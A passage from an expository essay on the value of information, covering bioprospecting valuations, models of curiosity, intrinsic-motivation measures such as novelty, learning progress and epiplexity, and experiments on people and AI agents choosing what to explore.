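This was meant as an upper limit, because they had chosen the success probability that made the extra species most valuable. Simpson (1997), in *Biodiversity Prospecting*, later gave $2.29 for western Ecuador and two cents for the California hotspot. He explained the low values using the example of caffeine, which is found in both tea and coffee. If useful compounds are common, most species are redundant, and if they are rare, the next species is unlikely to contain one.

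Rausser and Small (2000), in *Valuing Research Leads*, objected that nobody searches at random. Researchers can use ecology, past discoveries and traditional medicine to decide where to look. One anti-coagulant reached human trials after researchers had screened the venom of only 70 species of snake. In Rausser and Small's model, the company tests the most promising leads first and stops when one succeeds. A promising lead then still has value when leads are abundant, because it may spare the company a long search through poor ones.

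Suppose a success is worth 1,000, each test costs 1, and there is an unlimited supply of ordinary leads with p = 0.01. Finding a success among them takes 100 tests on average, so the project is worth 900. Adding one lead with p = 0.5 raises this to 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 900 − 1 = 949. The promising lead is therefore worth 49, while another ordinary lead is worth nothing. If a success were worth 2,000, the promising lead would still be worth 49, because the company is certain to succeed eventually with or without it. If tests cost half as much, the promising lead's value would also halve.

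The lead and the knowledge that it is promising are complements. A company would gain nothing from having the lead without being able to tell it from the ordinary ones, or from knowing it was promising without having access to it.

In their numerical example, Rausser and Small treated each 1,000-hectare parcel of land as a lead and ranked the parcels by their density of unique plants. They valued western Ecuador at $9,177 a hectare and the California hotspot at $0. They described these figures as an illustration, not as rigorous estimates, but the gap between $9,177 and $21 seemed to show how much prior knowledge was worth.

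Costello and Ward tested this by rerunning the example with the parcels searched in two other orders. The order made little difference. Western Ecuador was worth $8,836 in random order and $8,455 with the least promising parcels first. They then changed the assumptions behind the $21 figure one by one until it reached $9,177.

| Assumption | Simpson and colleagues | Rausser and Small | Effect on value |
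|---|---|---|---|
| Species available to test | 250,000 | 39,605 | × 12.5 |
| Share of species density counted | 0.25 | 1 | × 4 |
| Searches started per year | 10.5 | 26.4 | × 2.5 |
| Cost of testing a species | $3,600 | $914 | × 2.5 |
| Discounting multiplier (a coding slip) | 10 | 11 | × 1.1 |
| Leads differ in promise | No | Yes | × 1.2 |
| Best leads tested first | No | Yes | × 1.04 |

The number of other leads matters most. Rausser and Small left out species beyond the hotspots, which raised the chance that none of the available species would yield the drug from 5% to about 62%. With failure so likely, most of a parcel's value came from the chance that it alone would hold the drug, and the order of the search doesn't change that chance.

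Good prior evidence that the other 210,000 species were not worth testing would still have justified using the smaller number of species, and therefore the higher figure. Costello and Ward note that such evidence could considerably raise the value of the remaining leads. But they considered it unrealistic to exclude species outside the hotspots, since any of them might yield a drug.

They also made new estimates from published data and laboratory prices. With interchangeable species, the richest hotspot is worth $1.23 a hectare on average across the plausible assumptions, and about $300 under the most favourable ones. When species differ in promise and companies test the best first, the average rises to $14. Prior knowledge therefore raises the value by a much larger proportion than in Rausser and Small's example. This fits their theory, because the new estimates assume plentiful leads, and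 a lead's value then comes mainly from shortening the search. But $14 is probably too little to pay for conservation on a large scale. If extinctions left only 62,500 plant species, the average for interchangeable species would be $700.

All these models treat the leads as independent. Rausser and Small acknowledge that if related species tend to succeed or fail together, testing one also shows where to look next. A species could then be worth testing even if it was unlikely to contain a drug itself.

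### When the agent does not know what else it will learn

An agent in this position can average over the sets of facts it might have when it acts, as it can average over possible decisions. Write K for such a set and V(K) for the best expected payoff with it:

Value of a fact = Σ_K P(K) × [V(K with the fact) − V(K)]

The formula assumes that whether other facts turn up is not itself evidence about the state. If the agent will get the second hidden bit for free with probability r, the first bit is worth 0.5r. At a price of 0.1, it is worth buying when r is above 0.2.

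If the agent doesn't know how many other facts it will have, it has to average a fact's value over the possible numbers, rather than calculate the value at the average number. Suppose it will have either no other leads or 300, with equal probability. At p = 0.01 and R = 1,000, another lead is worth (10 + 0.5)/2, or about 5.2. An agent that assumed the average number, 150, would value it at only 2.2. A lead can be worth keeping in case the others never arrive, even if they probably will.

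An agent that cannot assign these probabilities may still know whether its facts are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a fact is worth at most what it would be worth alone, so the agent can reject any fact that costs more than that. If they are complements, a fact is worth at least that much, so rejecting it because it costs more may be a mistake.

The timing of a purchase also matters. Suppose each hidden bit costs 0.1, the first is always for sale, and the second will come up for sale with probability r. An agent that buys the first bit immediately expects a net gain of 0.4r − 0.1, which is a loss if r is below 0.25. An agent that waits for the second bit to come up for sale before buying both expects a net gain of 0.3r and never loses. If the first bit might not stay on sale, an agent that waits could miss the chance to buy it, so the agent again needs an estimate of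 r.

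## Can past usefulness predict the usefulness of facts not yet seen?

An agent deciding whether to buy the first hidden bit needs to know how likely the second is to come up for sale. If it has seen many such first bits, it can count how often the second one came up. It can likewise estimate the worth of an unfamiliar fact from what similar facts turned out to be worth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the risks of advanced AI, give an example in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. Someone notices an odd patch of dirt and has no reason to think it matters. A curious person might dig anyway and find buried treasure. It seems no calculation could justify digging, because nobody could list the benefits beforehand.

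Yudkowsky and Soares argue that past usefulness can be a guide, using human curiosity as an example. People are much more curious about some things than others. A strange squawk in the bathroom makes them very curious and a discoloured patch of ground slightly curious, but nobody is curious about why their hand is still attached to their wrist. Evolution shaped these differences according to which kinds of investigation proved useful. A mind without such instincts could study past cases of successful curiosity, form the concept of information that is "later valuable for non-obvious reasons", and work out which kinds of clue tend to lead to it. This method needs only the chance that a certain kind of information will prove useful, and roughly how useful, whereas the textbook formula adds up the benefits of specific answers.

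### Two kinds of clue

Suppose the caretaker of a large estate keeps a log of odd things and what came of investigating them.

| Kind of clue | Investigated | Useful | Gain when useful | Average gain | Usual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange noise | 50 | 10 | 40 | 8 | 2 |
| Discoloured ground | 200 | 4 | 100 | 2 | 3 |

A noise is worth 8 on average and costs 2 to investigate, so the caretaker should investigate every one. A patch of ground is worth 2 and costs 3 to investigate, so the caretaker should usually leave it alone. But if a patch lies beside a trench the caretaker is already digging and costs only 0.5 to investigate, the caretaker should investigate it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same policy of always investigating the noises and investigating the patches only when doing so costs little.

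Like Arrow's buyers, who judge information by the past value of similar information, the caretaker doesn't need a list of possible answers. But the average is a good guide only if future clues resemble the ones in the log.

### Rare large payoffs

The average for patches depends on only four finds. Suppose that one patch in 1,000 also hides a treasure worth 10,000. A patch is then worth 2 + 10 = 12 on average, four times the cost of digging. But there is an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) that 200 patches contain no treasure, in which case the caretaker will record an average of about 2 and stop digging. A caretaker who has found one treasure will record about 52, and will dig even when digging costs far more than a patch is worth. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one treasure, the caretaker would need to dig about 3,000 patches, at a cost of 9,000.

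There may be treasure even if the log records none. If 1.5% of patches hid a treasure, a sample of 200 would still contain none about 5% of the time. The caretaker therefore can't rule out that treasure adds as much as 150 to the average value of a patch. A better estimate has to come from outside the log, such as from how often anyone in the district has dug up treasure.

The log is a better guide to the usefulness of noises, because their payoffs are frequent and similar in size. The average of 8 has a standard error of about 2.3, so the true average is probably well above the cost of 2.

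### Clues that nobody follows up

The caretaker finds out what a clue was worth only by investigating it. MacIver (2020) describes the resulting bias in a notebook entry that recommends reading outside one's comfort zone. People who try only what they expect to be good can discover their mistakes about those things, but never about the things they avoid.

This tends to make an agent too pessimistic. When early luck makes a kind of clue look better than it is, the agent keeps investigating and the average falls, but when early luck makes it look worse, the agent stops and the low average stays in the log. Noises are useful one time in five, so a new caretaker has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of finding the first five useless. A caretaker who gives up then will never learn that noises are worth four times the effort of investigating them.

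An agent can correct such mistakes by occasionally trying something that looks bad. How much this is worth depends on how often the agent will meet the same thing again. Suppose a café is either good, so that each visit is worth 1, or bad, so that each visit costs 1. An agent thinks there is a 30% chance that it is good, and one visit will settle the matter. If the agent will have n later chances to go back, the first visit is worth:

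0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × n = 0.3n − 0.4

With one later chance, the agent should stay away, because it would lose 0.1 on average. With two it would gain 0.2, and with ten it would gain 2.6.

In *The value of approaching bad things*, Rich and Gureckis worked out how the probability of meeting an object again should affect whether to approach or avoid it. In a large online experiment, they found that most people took account of both their uncertainty and the value of the information. In later experiments, reported in *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information* (2018), they found that people explored a prospect more when they expected to encounter it more often. People who didn't know how many encounters to expect still responded to how common each prospect was relative to the others.

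### Which kind a fact belongs to

The estimate also depends on how the agent sorts its clues. Suppose all four of the caretaker's finds came from the 20 patches beside old walls. The average for discoloured ground is 2, but it is 20 for discoloured ground beside an old wall, so the choice of average could change whether the caretaker digs the next patch beside a wall.

The narrower kind matches the new patch more closely, but it contains only 20 cases. If the caretaker also sorts patches by colour, size and season, most new patches will be the first of their kind and have no record. The link with walls could also be a coincidence, since anyone who compares enough features of 200 patches will find one that the four finds happen to share.

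Statisticians often compromise by mixing the two averages. If the broad average counts for as much as 20 extra cases, the estimate for a patch beside a wall is (20 × 20 + 20 × 2)/40 = 11. The right weight for the broad average depends on how much the kinds of patch differ, and the caretaker can estimate that only from records of many kinds.

### Need probability

The average gain from a kind of fact depends on its need probability, which is the chance that the agent will have a use for it, and on how much it then helps. The psychologists Anderson and Schooler used need probability to explain human memory in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991). They argued that no memory can keep an unlimited number of items instantly available, so a good one makes the items most likely to be needed the easiest to reach. In their account, a search of memory goes through items from the highest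 need probability p to the lowest and stops when pG is less than C, where G is the gain from a successful retrieval and C is the cost of considering one more item. If G is 100 and C is 1, the search stops at items with less than a 1% chance of being the one needed.

Anderson and Schooler studied two years of *New York Times* headlines, recordings of what people said to children, and nearly five years of Anderson's e-mail to find out whether past use predicts need. They treated each appearance of a word or sender as a demand on memory. For instance, a reader who sees "Qaddafi" in a headline has to recall who he is to decide whether to read the article. They used an item's appearances over 100 days, or 100 utterances, to predict whether it would appear on the next day or in the next utterance.

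An item's chance of appearing was proportional to how often it had appeared before. A word that had been in the headlines on 30 of the last 100 days had about a 30% chance of appearing the next day. For e-mail senders the chance was 0.9 times the past proportion, and for words spoken to children it was 0.76 times. Anderson and Schooler attribute the shortfall to new items, which account for some of the later appearances.

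Items that had appeared recently were also more likely to appear again. Each time the gap since an item's last appearance doubled, the odds that it would appear next fell by about 40%. On the fitted curve, a headline word last seen one day earlier had about a 12% chance of appearing, and one last seen ten days earlier had under a 3% chance.

The spacing of appearances mattered too. Among items that had appeared exactly twice, those with appearances close together were more likely to come up again soon afterwards, but after a long gap, those with appearances further apart were more likely to return. Anderson and Schooler explain that a cluster of appearances long ago probably reflects a brief burst of interest that has since ended.

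Human memory follows similar patterns. People remember material better the more often they have practised it, forget it quickly at first and then more slowly, and retain it longer if they study it at widely spaced times. Anderson and Schooler conclude that memory has this form because the environment does, though they accept that someone could still call the match a coincidence. They claim only that memory's results parallel those of correct statistical inference, not that memory performs explicit statistics.

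Their data show how often people needed an item but not how much it mattered. An agent that kept only what it was likely to need would forget the antidote to a rare poison. The data also cover only items that had appeared before, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an agent is to need something it has never encountered.

### A model of curiosity

*A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017) uses need probability to explain what people choose to learn. In its model, an agent will meet some items again and earn a reward for each correct response, but it doesn't have time to study every item. Dubey and Griffiths's later paper, *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, adds a learning rate γ, which is higher for items that are easier to learn.

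1. The agent's confidence c is the probability that it knows the right response to an item. After h exposures to the item, c = 1 − e^(−γh), so each exposure adds less than the one before.
2. If p is an item's need probability, the value of everything the agent knows is V = Σ p × c. This is its chance of responding correctly to the next item.
3. The agent should study the item that raises V fastest. The rate of increase for an item is dV/dh = γp e^(−γh), which equals γp(1 − c). Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity approximates this quantity.

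Psychologists had disagreed about whether people are most curious about new things or about things they partly know. In this model, the answer depends on how p is related to h. If the agent is equally likely to need any item, p is constant and curiosity is highest for new items, where confidence is zero. If the agent tends to need what it has met often, p is proportional to h and curiosity is proportional to h e^(−γh). Curiosity is then highest for partly known items, because it is zero for a new item, which the agent will probably never need, and close to zero for one it knows well.

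The table shows both cases for γ = 0.5, with curiosity as a percentage of its highest value.

| Exposures | Confidence | Curiosity if need is the same for all items | Curiosity if need rises with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 61% | 82% |
| 2 | 63% | 37% | 100% |
| 4 | 86% | 14% | 74% |
| 8 | 98% | 2% | 20% |

Dubey and Griffiths give the example of someone in San Francisco who is more curious about the weather there than in Kakamega, a town in Kenya. If this person is about to move to Kakamega for a job, their past experience is no longer a good guide to what they will need to know, and they become curious about the unfamiliar town.

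### Experiments on curiosity and need

To test the model, Dubey and Griffiths recruited 303 people online. Participants rated how curious they were about each of 40 trivia questions and how confident they were that they knew the answer. They then went through the questions again and could reveal any answer by waiting ten seconds. Finally, they answered ten of the questions and earned $0.08 for each one they got right. Before choosing which answers to reveal, one group learned that the final ten were more likely to be questions they had felt confident about, while the other learned that all 40 were equally likely to be included.

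Both groups were at first most curious about questions on which they were moderately confident. The group expecting familiar questions later revealed the answers to those questions most often. In the other group, people were more likely to reveal an answer the less confident they were, and the fitted probability of revealing it was 27 percentage points higher at zero confidence than at full confidence. Dubey and Griffiths excluded people who revealed every answer or none, which left 253 people in this analysis.

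In a second experiment, 209 people had 30 guesses to practise three games before playing one of them for a $0.25 bonus. The games required them to discover sequences of one, three or six arrow keys. The table shows how the average participant divided the 30 guesses.

| Group | Easy game | Medium game | Hard game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games equally likely, 4 warm-up guesses per game | 6.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 |
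| Games equally likely, 8 warm-up guesses per game | 4.2 | 12.5 | 13.3 |
| Hard game 80% likely, 4 warm-up guesses per game | 4.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

People moved on to the hard game sooner if they had practiced more, and they spent the most time on it when they were likely to need it. Both results fit the model. But the participants knew the need probabilities and could earn money by using them, so the experiments don't show how well people estimate need for themselves. Dubey and Griffiths also count any search for information as curiosity, even if the person wouldn't have wanted the answer without a bonus.

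Dubey, Griffiths and Lombrozo, in *If it's important, then I am curious*, tried to change what people considered useful, without paying them for correct answers. They gave 240 people one article on fruit flies and one on rats. One article stressed the medical benefits of studying the animal, and the other cast doubt on them. Curiosity rose by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale after the favourable article and by 0.44 after the doubtful one. When participants then chose five more facts to read, they picked on average three about the animal described as useful and two about the other.

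A second experiment, with 203 people, compared three articles on fruit flies. Curiosity rose most, by 1.15 points, after the article on their importance to medicine. It rose less after the one on their importance to the environment, and the one with interesting facts about their reproduction made no significant difference. Dubey and colleagues caution that participants may have given the ratings they thought the researchers wanted, and that the experiments measured only short-term effects.

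*Developmental Change in What Elicits Curiosity* (Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, 2021) tested whether curiosity tracks how much a person expects to learn. Fifty-five adults and 55 children aged five to nine played with virtual candy machines while a cartoon squirrel secretly interfered on a third of the turns. After each turn, they rated how much they wanted to know whether the squirrel had caused the result. Expected learning was the best predictor of curiosity in both groups, and a stronger one in adults.

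In Dubey and Griffiths's model, someone who overestimates need probability will be curious about useless things. They suggest that television detective dramas exploit this. Knowing who murdered a friend would be extremely valuable, and good acting makes a fictional murder feel similar. They compare these dramas to doughnuts, which appeal to a taste for sugar and fat that helped people survive when both were scarce.

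### Does a mind need a drive to be curious?

If curiosity can mislead people in this way, an agent might do better to calculate what is worth learning. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Why would AI want to be friendly?*, argued that an AI needs no separate motive to be curious, because learning about the world would help it achieve whatever else it wanted. *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* adds that any capable mind has to investigate things it doesn't understand, but can do so without enjoying it or valuing it for its own sake. An AI that already estimates the value of information would have no reason to add a feeling of delight, just as a driver has no reason to take a pill that makes opening car doors delightful and might lead them to open and close the door all day.

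Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that human curiosity is out of date because it evolved long before science. People may enjoy the story that Thor throws lightning bolts and be bored by the mathematics of lightning, which is far more useful. A mind that calculated the value of information could adjust to new kinds of useful knowledge much faster than evolution can.

One objection is that this describes a mind that can already plan and doesn't explain how it learned to. At the start of training, an AI system has no record of which investigations prove useful. If rewards are rare, it may never find one. Designers therefore often add an artificial reward for exploring, which gives the system something to learn from. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) describes research by Sorg and colleagues showing that an agent with limited reasoning ability can do better at a task by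 pursuing a substitute reward instead of the true one. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Christensen (2026) found that a small, avoidable penalty for exploratory actions made agents settle on poor policies, even though the best policy had not changed. Adding either of two exploration bonuses solved the problem.

Other recent work suggests that ordinary rewards can be enough to make a model explore. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a language model to choose among three slot machines with unknown odds, and rewarded it only for winning. The odds stayed the same for a random number of rounds and then changed. The model explored only when it could later use what it learned. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge of the odds scores 1, it scored 0.70 when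 the odds lasted 30 rounds on average, but only 0.04 when they lasted one. Its score also fell to about zero when its memory was very short.

This only partly answers the objection. Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on records of random choices, so it never had to find the rewards by itself. The model also may not have been calculating the value of information. It explored the slot machines just as well when its training gave it no credit for wins in later rounds, apparently because uncertainty about which machine was best made its choices vary. But in a maze-like game, removing that credit lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

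Language models can also learn habits of exploration from many different tasks. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents do not explore reliably by default, but that training them to maximize reward over several attempts leads them to gather information in the early ones. The trained agents also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes a similar method, which teaches a model to seek only the information its task requires. These learned habits are hard to classify as either a drive or a calculation, since the systems learn from experience when to explore without necessarily estimating what each fact is worth.

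Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI rewarded for exploring early in training might develop drives of its own. They expect those drives to differ from human curiosity, and they think an AI able to change itself might well replace them with a more efficient calculation. They call this the most likely outcome, but not certain.

An agent that made this change could lose useful information. A drive shaped over millions of cases can reflect benefits as rare as the caretaker's treasure, which probably wouldn't appear in the agent's own log. The agent could instead treat an urge to investigate something as evidence that similar things were once worth investigating, and give that evidence less weight the more the agent's circumstances have changed since the drive developed.

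## Can novelty, surprise or learnability stand in for usefulness?

A caretaker with a long log of clues can estimate what the next clue is worth. A new caretaker has no log, but can still measure how new something is to them, how badly they predict it, or how fast their predictions are improving. An agent pursues stand-in measures like these because it cannot compute usefulness directly.

### Five measures and three lamps

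Researchers have tried many stand-ins, most of them well before 2025. Five are enough to show how they differ.

- Novelty is −log₂ of the share of the agent's past looks that went to a thing. Something that took one look in eight scores 3.
- Prediction error, or surprise, is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave to what it then saw. A certainty scores 0 and a coin toss scores 1.
- Expected information gain is the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, the quantity by which Kelly's gambler values tips.
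- Learning progress is the agent's average prediction error over an earlier stretch of tries, minus its average over the latest stretch. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues used it in the 2000s to let robots choose what to practise.
- Compression progress, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed, is the number of bits by which a newly learned regularity shortens the agent's record of what it has seen.

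Suppose an agent looks in turn at three lamps, and each lamp is either on or off whenever the agent looks at it. The solved lamp repeats a pattern of four on-or-off states that the agent knows. The learnable lamp also repeats a pattern of four states, but the agent doesn't know which of the 16 possible patterns it follows. The random lamp follows coin tosses, and the agent knows this.

| Measure | Solved lamp | Learnable lamp, looks 1–4 | Learnable lamp, looks 5–8 | Learnable lamp, looks 9–12 | Random lamp |
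|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Prediction error per look | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Expected information gain per look | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress since the last four looks | 0 | none yet | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Compression progress | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each of the learnable lamp's first four flashes halves the list of possible patterns, and from the fifth flash on, the agent predicts the lamp perfectly. Recording eight flashes one by one takes 8 bits, but storing the pattern and repeating it takes only 4.

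An agent that seeks prediction error will learn the pattern and then watch the random lamp forever, because nothing else still surprises it. AI researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *End-to-End Autonomous Exploration with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Intrinsic Motivation* describes a test in which a screen showed new random pixels at every step, and an agent that sought prediction error soon stopped exploring.

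Whether a novelty-seeking agent gets stuck watching noise depends on which observations it treats as the same. If it treats each lamp as one thing, all three lamps are equally novel. If it treats every run of 20 flashes as a separate picture, the random lamp can show about a million pictures, and nearly every one the agent sees will be new, while a repeating lamp can show at most four.

The other three measures avoid the trap but have other problems. To calculate information gain, an agent needs a list of possible explanations with probabilities. Learning progress requires only a record of errors, but it registers learning late. The agent learns the pattern during looks 1 to 4, but its score rises only during looks 5 to 8, when nothing is left to learn. Luck can also look like progress. If the agent counts its right guesses in blocks of four, its success rate on the random lamp will change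 by 0.27 on average from one block to the next, about half the real improvement on the learnable lamp. Blocks of 100 would reduce this to 0.06, but the agent would take much longer to notice real progress.

### A useful pattern and a useless one

Suppose the learnable lamp's pattern is the code for a door with a prize of 10 behind it, and the agent will have one try. A fourth lamp repeats another unknown pattern, which opens nothing. The two lamps get identical scores on all five measures at every look. Yet the fourth lamp's pattern is worth nothing, while the door's pattern is worth 9.4, the prize minus the 0.6 that a blind guess would earn on average.

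Some useful facts have no pattern. If the random lamp's next four flashes set tomorrow's door code, they would be worth 9.4 too. But they wouldn't help the agent predict later flashes, so learning progress and compression progress would both be zero. The first 20 digits of the safe's combination are also random, and they are worth nearly 10 to an agent with a deadline.

Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge is Reward*, proposed a reward that does distinguish the two patterns. After each observation, the agent estimates what it would earn if it stopped learning, picked one possibility at random according to its beliefs, and acted as if that were true. Its reward is any payoff it has just received plus the change in this estimate. The agent would receive about 0.6, 1.25, 2.5 and 5 for the four flashes of the door's lamp, adding up to the full 9.4, and nothing for the useless lamp. But it can calculate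 this reward only if it knows about the door, so the method speeds up learning for a known problem but can't replace a forecast of unknown problems.

### Structure that a limited observer can learn

Learning progress depends on what one agent has learned so far. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead asked how much structure any observer with a given amount of computing time could find in a dataset. They call this epiplexity and define it as follows:

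1. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the possible data X, and draw samples from them, within a time limit T.
2. Add the length of the program in bits, |P|, to the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help, E[log₂ 1/P(X)].
3. Let P* be the program with the smallest total.
4. The epiplexity of the data is |P*|. The rest of the total, E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is the "time-bounded entropy", the part that stays random to this observer.

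A thousand flashes of the random lamp have 1,000 bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity. A repeating lamp has little of either, since a very short program predicts it perfectly. Data have high epiplexity only if a long program predicts them much better than a short one. Epiplexity doesn't depend on whether the agent has already learned the pattern, although Finzi and colleagues define a variant that takes an existing model as given.

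They use epiplexity to explain three apparent paradoxes, in which standard information theory seems to conflict with experience.

- In the standard theory, processing data by a fixed rule cannot add information. Yet the program AlphaZero learned to play superhuman chess from the rules alone. The rules determine everything it learned, but an observer with limited time can't work it all out from them, just as the agent at the safe can't try every combination.
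- The total information in two facts does not depend on which comes first. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than in reverse, and multiplying two primes is far easier than recovering them from their product.
- A model trained to predict data can supposedly learn no more than the process that produced them. Yet the author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, while a reader has to work backwards from the clues.

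To test the third point, Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of eight symbols from tables of probabilities and showed a model only part of each table. The model learned to use the visible part and infer the rest from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequences did no inference. Epiplexity was higher when the model saw part of the table than when it saw all or none of it.

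Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up how far the prediction error is above its final level at each training step. For the learnable lamp, the error is 1 bit for four looks and then 0, so the sum is 4 bits, the length of the pattern. For the random lamp, the error never falls, so the sum is zero.

In one experiment, models had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a fixed rule, which set each cell's next value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The experiment compared three rules that are about equally simple to write down. Rule 15 produced simple periodic patterns that a model learned quickly, so it had little epiplexity. Rule 30 had almost none, because a model never learned to predict the rows it produced. Under rule 54, predictions kept improving with more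 computing, and epiplexity was high. In a related test of rule 54, epiplexity eventually fell once a model had enough computing power to simulate the rule step by step, because it no longer needed a long list of shortcuts.

In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, text had the most epiplexity and images the least. More than 99% of the information in the images was random to the models. Finzi and colleagues suggest that text's higher epiplexity helps explain why training on it improves performance on a wide range of other tasks.

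They also trained models on chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final board, and the other gave the board first, so the model had to work out how the game had reached it. The board-first format had higher epiplexity. After further training, the board-first model was significantly better than the other at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at chess puzzles.

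In 2025, Jiang and colleagues published a method for choosing the text used to train language models. It favours the kinds of text on which a model's error is falling fastest, which is close to choosing by learning progress. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 125 billion tokens (word fragments) chosen this way, did better across seven later tasks than one trained on the usual mixture, and it predicted two other text collections better. Finzi and colleagues found that the selected text had higher epiplexity. The method had not used any of these tests to choose the text.

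Finzi and colleagues state that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content". A model can learn a great deal from data without any of it being relevant to a particular task. They give randomly generated access keys as an example of data with almost nothing to learn, but the right key may be more useful than a library of books to someone locked out of an account.

### Exploring before the goal appears

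Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, tested stand-ins for usefulness by simulating agents in 135 kinds of environment, each with 100 states arranged in rooms and corridors. An agent explored for 2,000 steps in pursuit of one measure. Only after this exploration, a goal appeared in a random state, and the agent had up to 1,000 steps to reach it.

Agents that had sought information gain generally did best when they knew where the goal was, because they had built an accurate map. When agents had to find the goal by continuing to explore, novelty-seekers did best, because they kept returning to every part of the environment. A reward of three parts information gain to one part novelty came close to the best result in both cases. Agents that sought surprise ended up spending much of their time in rooms where actions had random results.

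The ranking varied with the environment. In environments with a room that was easy to enter and hard to leave, agents that sought information gain kept entering it because they tried every action, while novelty-seekers mostly avoided it. In environments with many branching paths, novelty-seekers missed whole branches because they chose known but rarely visited places over actions they had never tried. Gruaz and colleagues did not test learning progress. Their agents also had perfect memories, so a bounded agent might need a different mixture.

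### Language models that choose what to practise

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) used learning progress to guide a small language model in a text game. The game had 25,000 goals, such as picking up an object or raising an animal, but 80% were impossible because the scene lacked something the model needed. Only 0.1% involved raising a carnivore, the hardest task. Impossible goals can trap an agent much as noise does, since it can practise them forever without improving.

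The model estimated its own chance of success at each goal, C(g), and compared it with an earlier estimate:

Learning progress on goal g = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

It then practised goals in proportion to their scores, with some random choices. Taking the absolute value also made it return to goals it was forgetting. Because the estimates came from a language model, practising one goal also updated the estimates for similar ones. After 500,000 attempts, the model succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. Neither choosing goals at random nor tracking each goal separately achieved this. A method that used experts' groupings of the goals learned faster still, mainly because it could dismiss the impossible goals as a group.

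Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals with unfamiliar ones partway through training. When the model had been improving at raising carnivores, it quickly recognized similar new goals and kept improving. But when it had mastered the easy goals and was making no progress on the rest, its progress scores were zero for every goal, so they couldn't guide its choice. It had to try goals at random until it started improving at one.

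Without such a signal, some models practise what they can already do. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let 175 people and five models from 2025 choose which of six potions to brew in each of 144 rounds. None of them knew that a test on every potion would follow. People brewed the right recipe 40% of the time while choosing freely and 64% on the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B did better than people in the free rounds, but their scores fell sharply on the test because they had kept repeating recipes they knew. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored more widely and scored almost perfectly on the potions it had been free to practise. Asking the models to reason step by step made the drop somewhat smaller.

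*Is this machine playing?* (2026) observes that in most earlier systems whose agents set their own goals, an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, still defined what counted as development. It asks what a capable agent will do if nobody supplies such a signal.

### Do people follow learning progress?

Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, gave 382 people 250 turns each at guessing what monsters liked to eat. Three families of monsters followed rules of increasing difficulty, and the fourth had random tastes. Players could choose any family on each turn. About half were told to learn as much as possible about all four families for a later test.

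This group spent 37% of its turns on the random family, compared with 23% for the people who could play as they liked. Trying to learn made the random family more attractive, because low scores suggested that people needed to work on it more. In both groups, the model that best predicted most people's choices combined their recent success rate with their learning progress, measured as the change in success within their last 15 turns on a family. Of the people who mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose whatever they were worst at. Ten and colleagues didn't assign these strategies, so other differences between the players may explain part of the gap.

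Young children show a similar preference. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, found that 102 four-year-olds playing a hiding game preferred characters that were newer to them and offered more learning progress. Children who cared more about progress also learned better. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, people tended to stay with an activity while they were improving, then used both novelty and expected progress to choose the next one. Novelty can help with that choice because an agent has no record of progress on an activity it hasn't tried.

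Seeking novelty can also keep people exploring where there is nothing useful to find. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 57 people search a network of images for cash prizes of 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. One region contained 50 images that appeared in random order. Each player had to find a prize five times, and in practice always found the same one. Those who found the 2-franc prize had reason to look for a better one, but their searches never got shorter, even though they could have learned that the random region held no prizes. Some players kept visiting it after finding the 4-franc prize, which they knew was the highest. A model in which people seek novelty predicted their choices better than models in which they seek surprise or information gain.

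This seems to conflict with the simulations, in which random rooms did not trap novelty-seekers. The size of the random region may explain the difference. An agent that divides its time evenly among places would spend about 16% of it in a random room with 16 of 100 states, but 86% in a random region with 50 of the 58 images that were not prizes. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare their random region to scrolling through social media, where there is always another new video.

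### When a stand-in tracks usefulness

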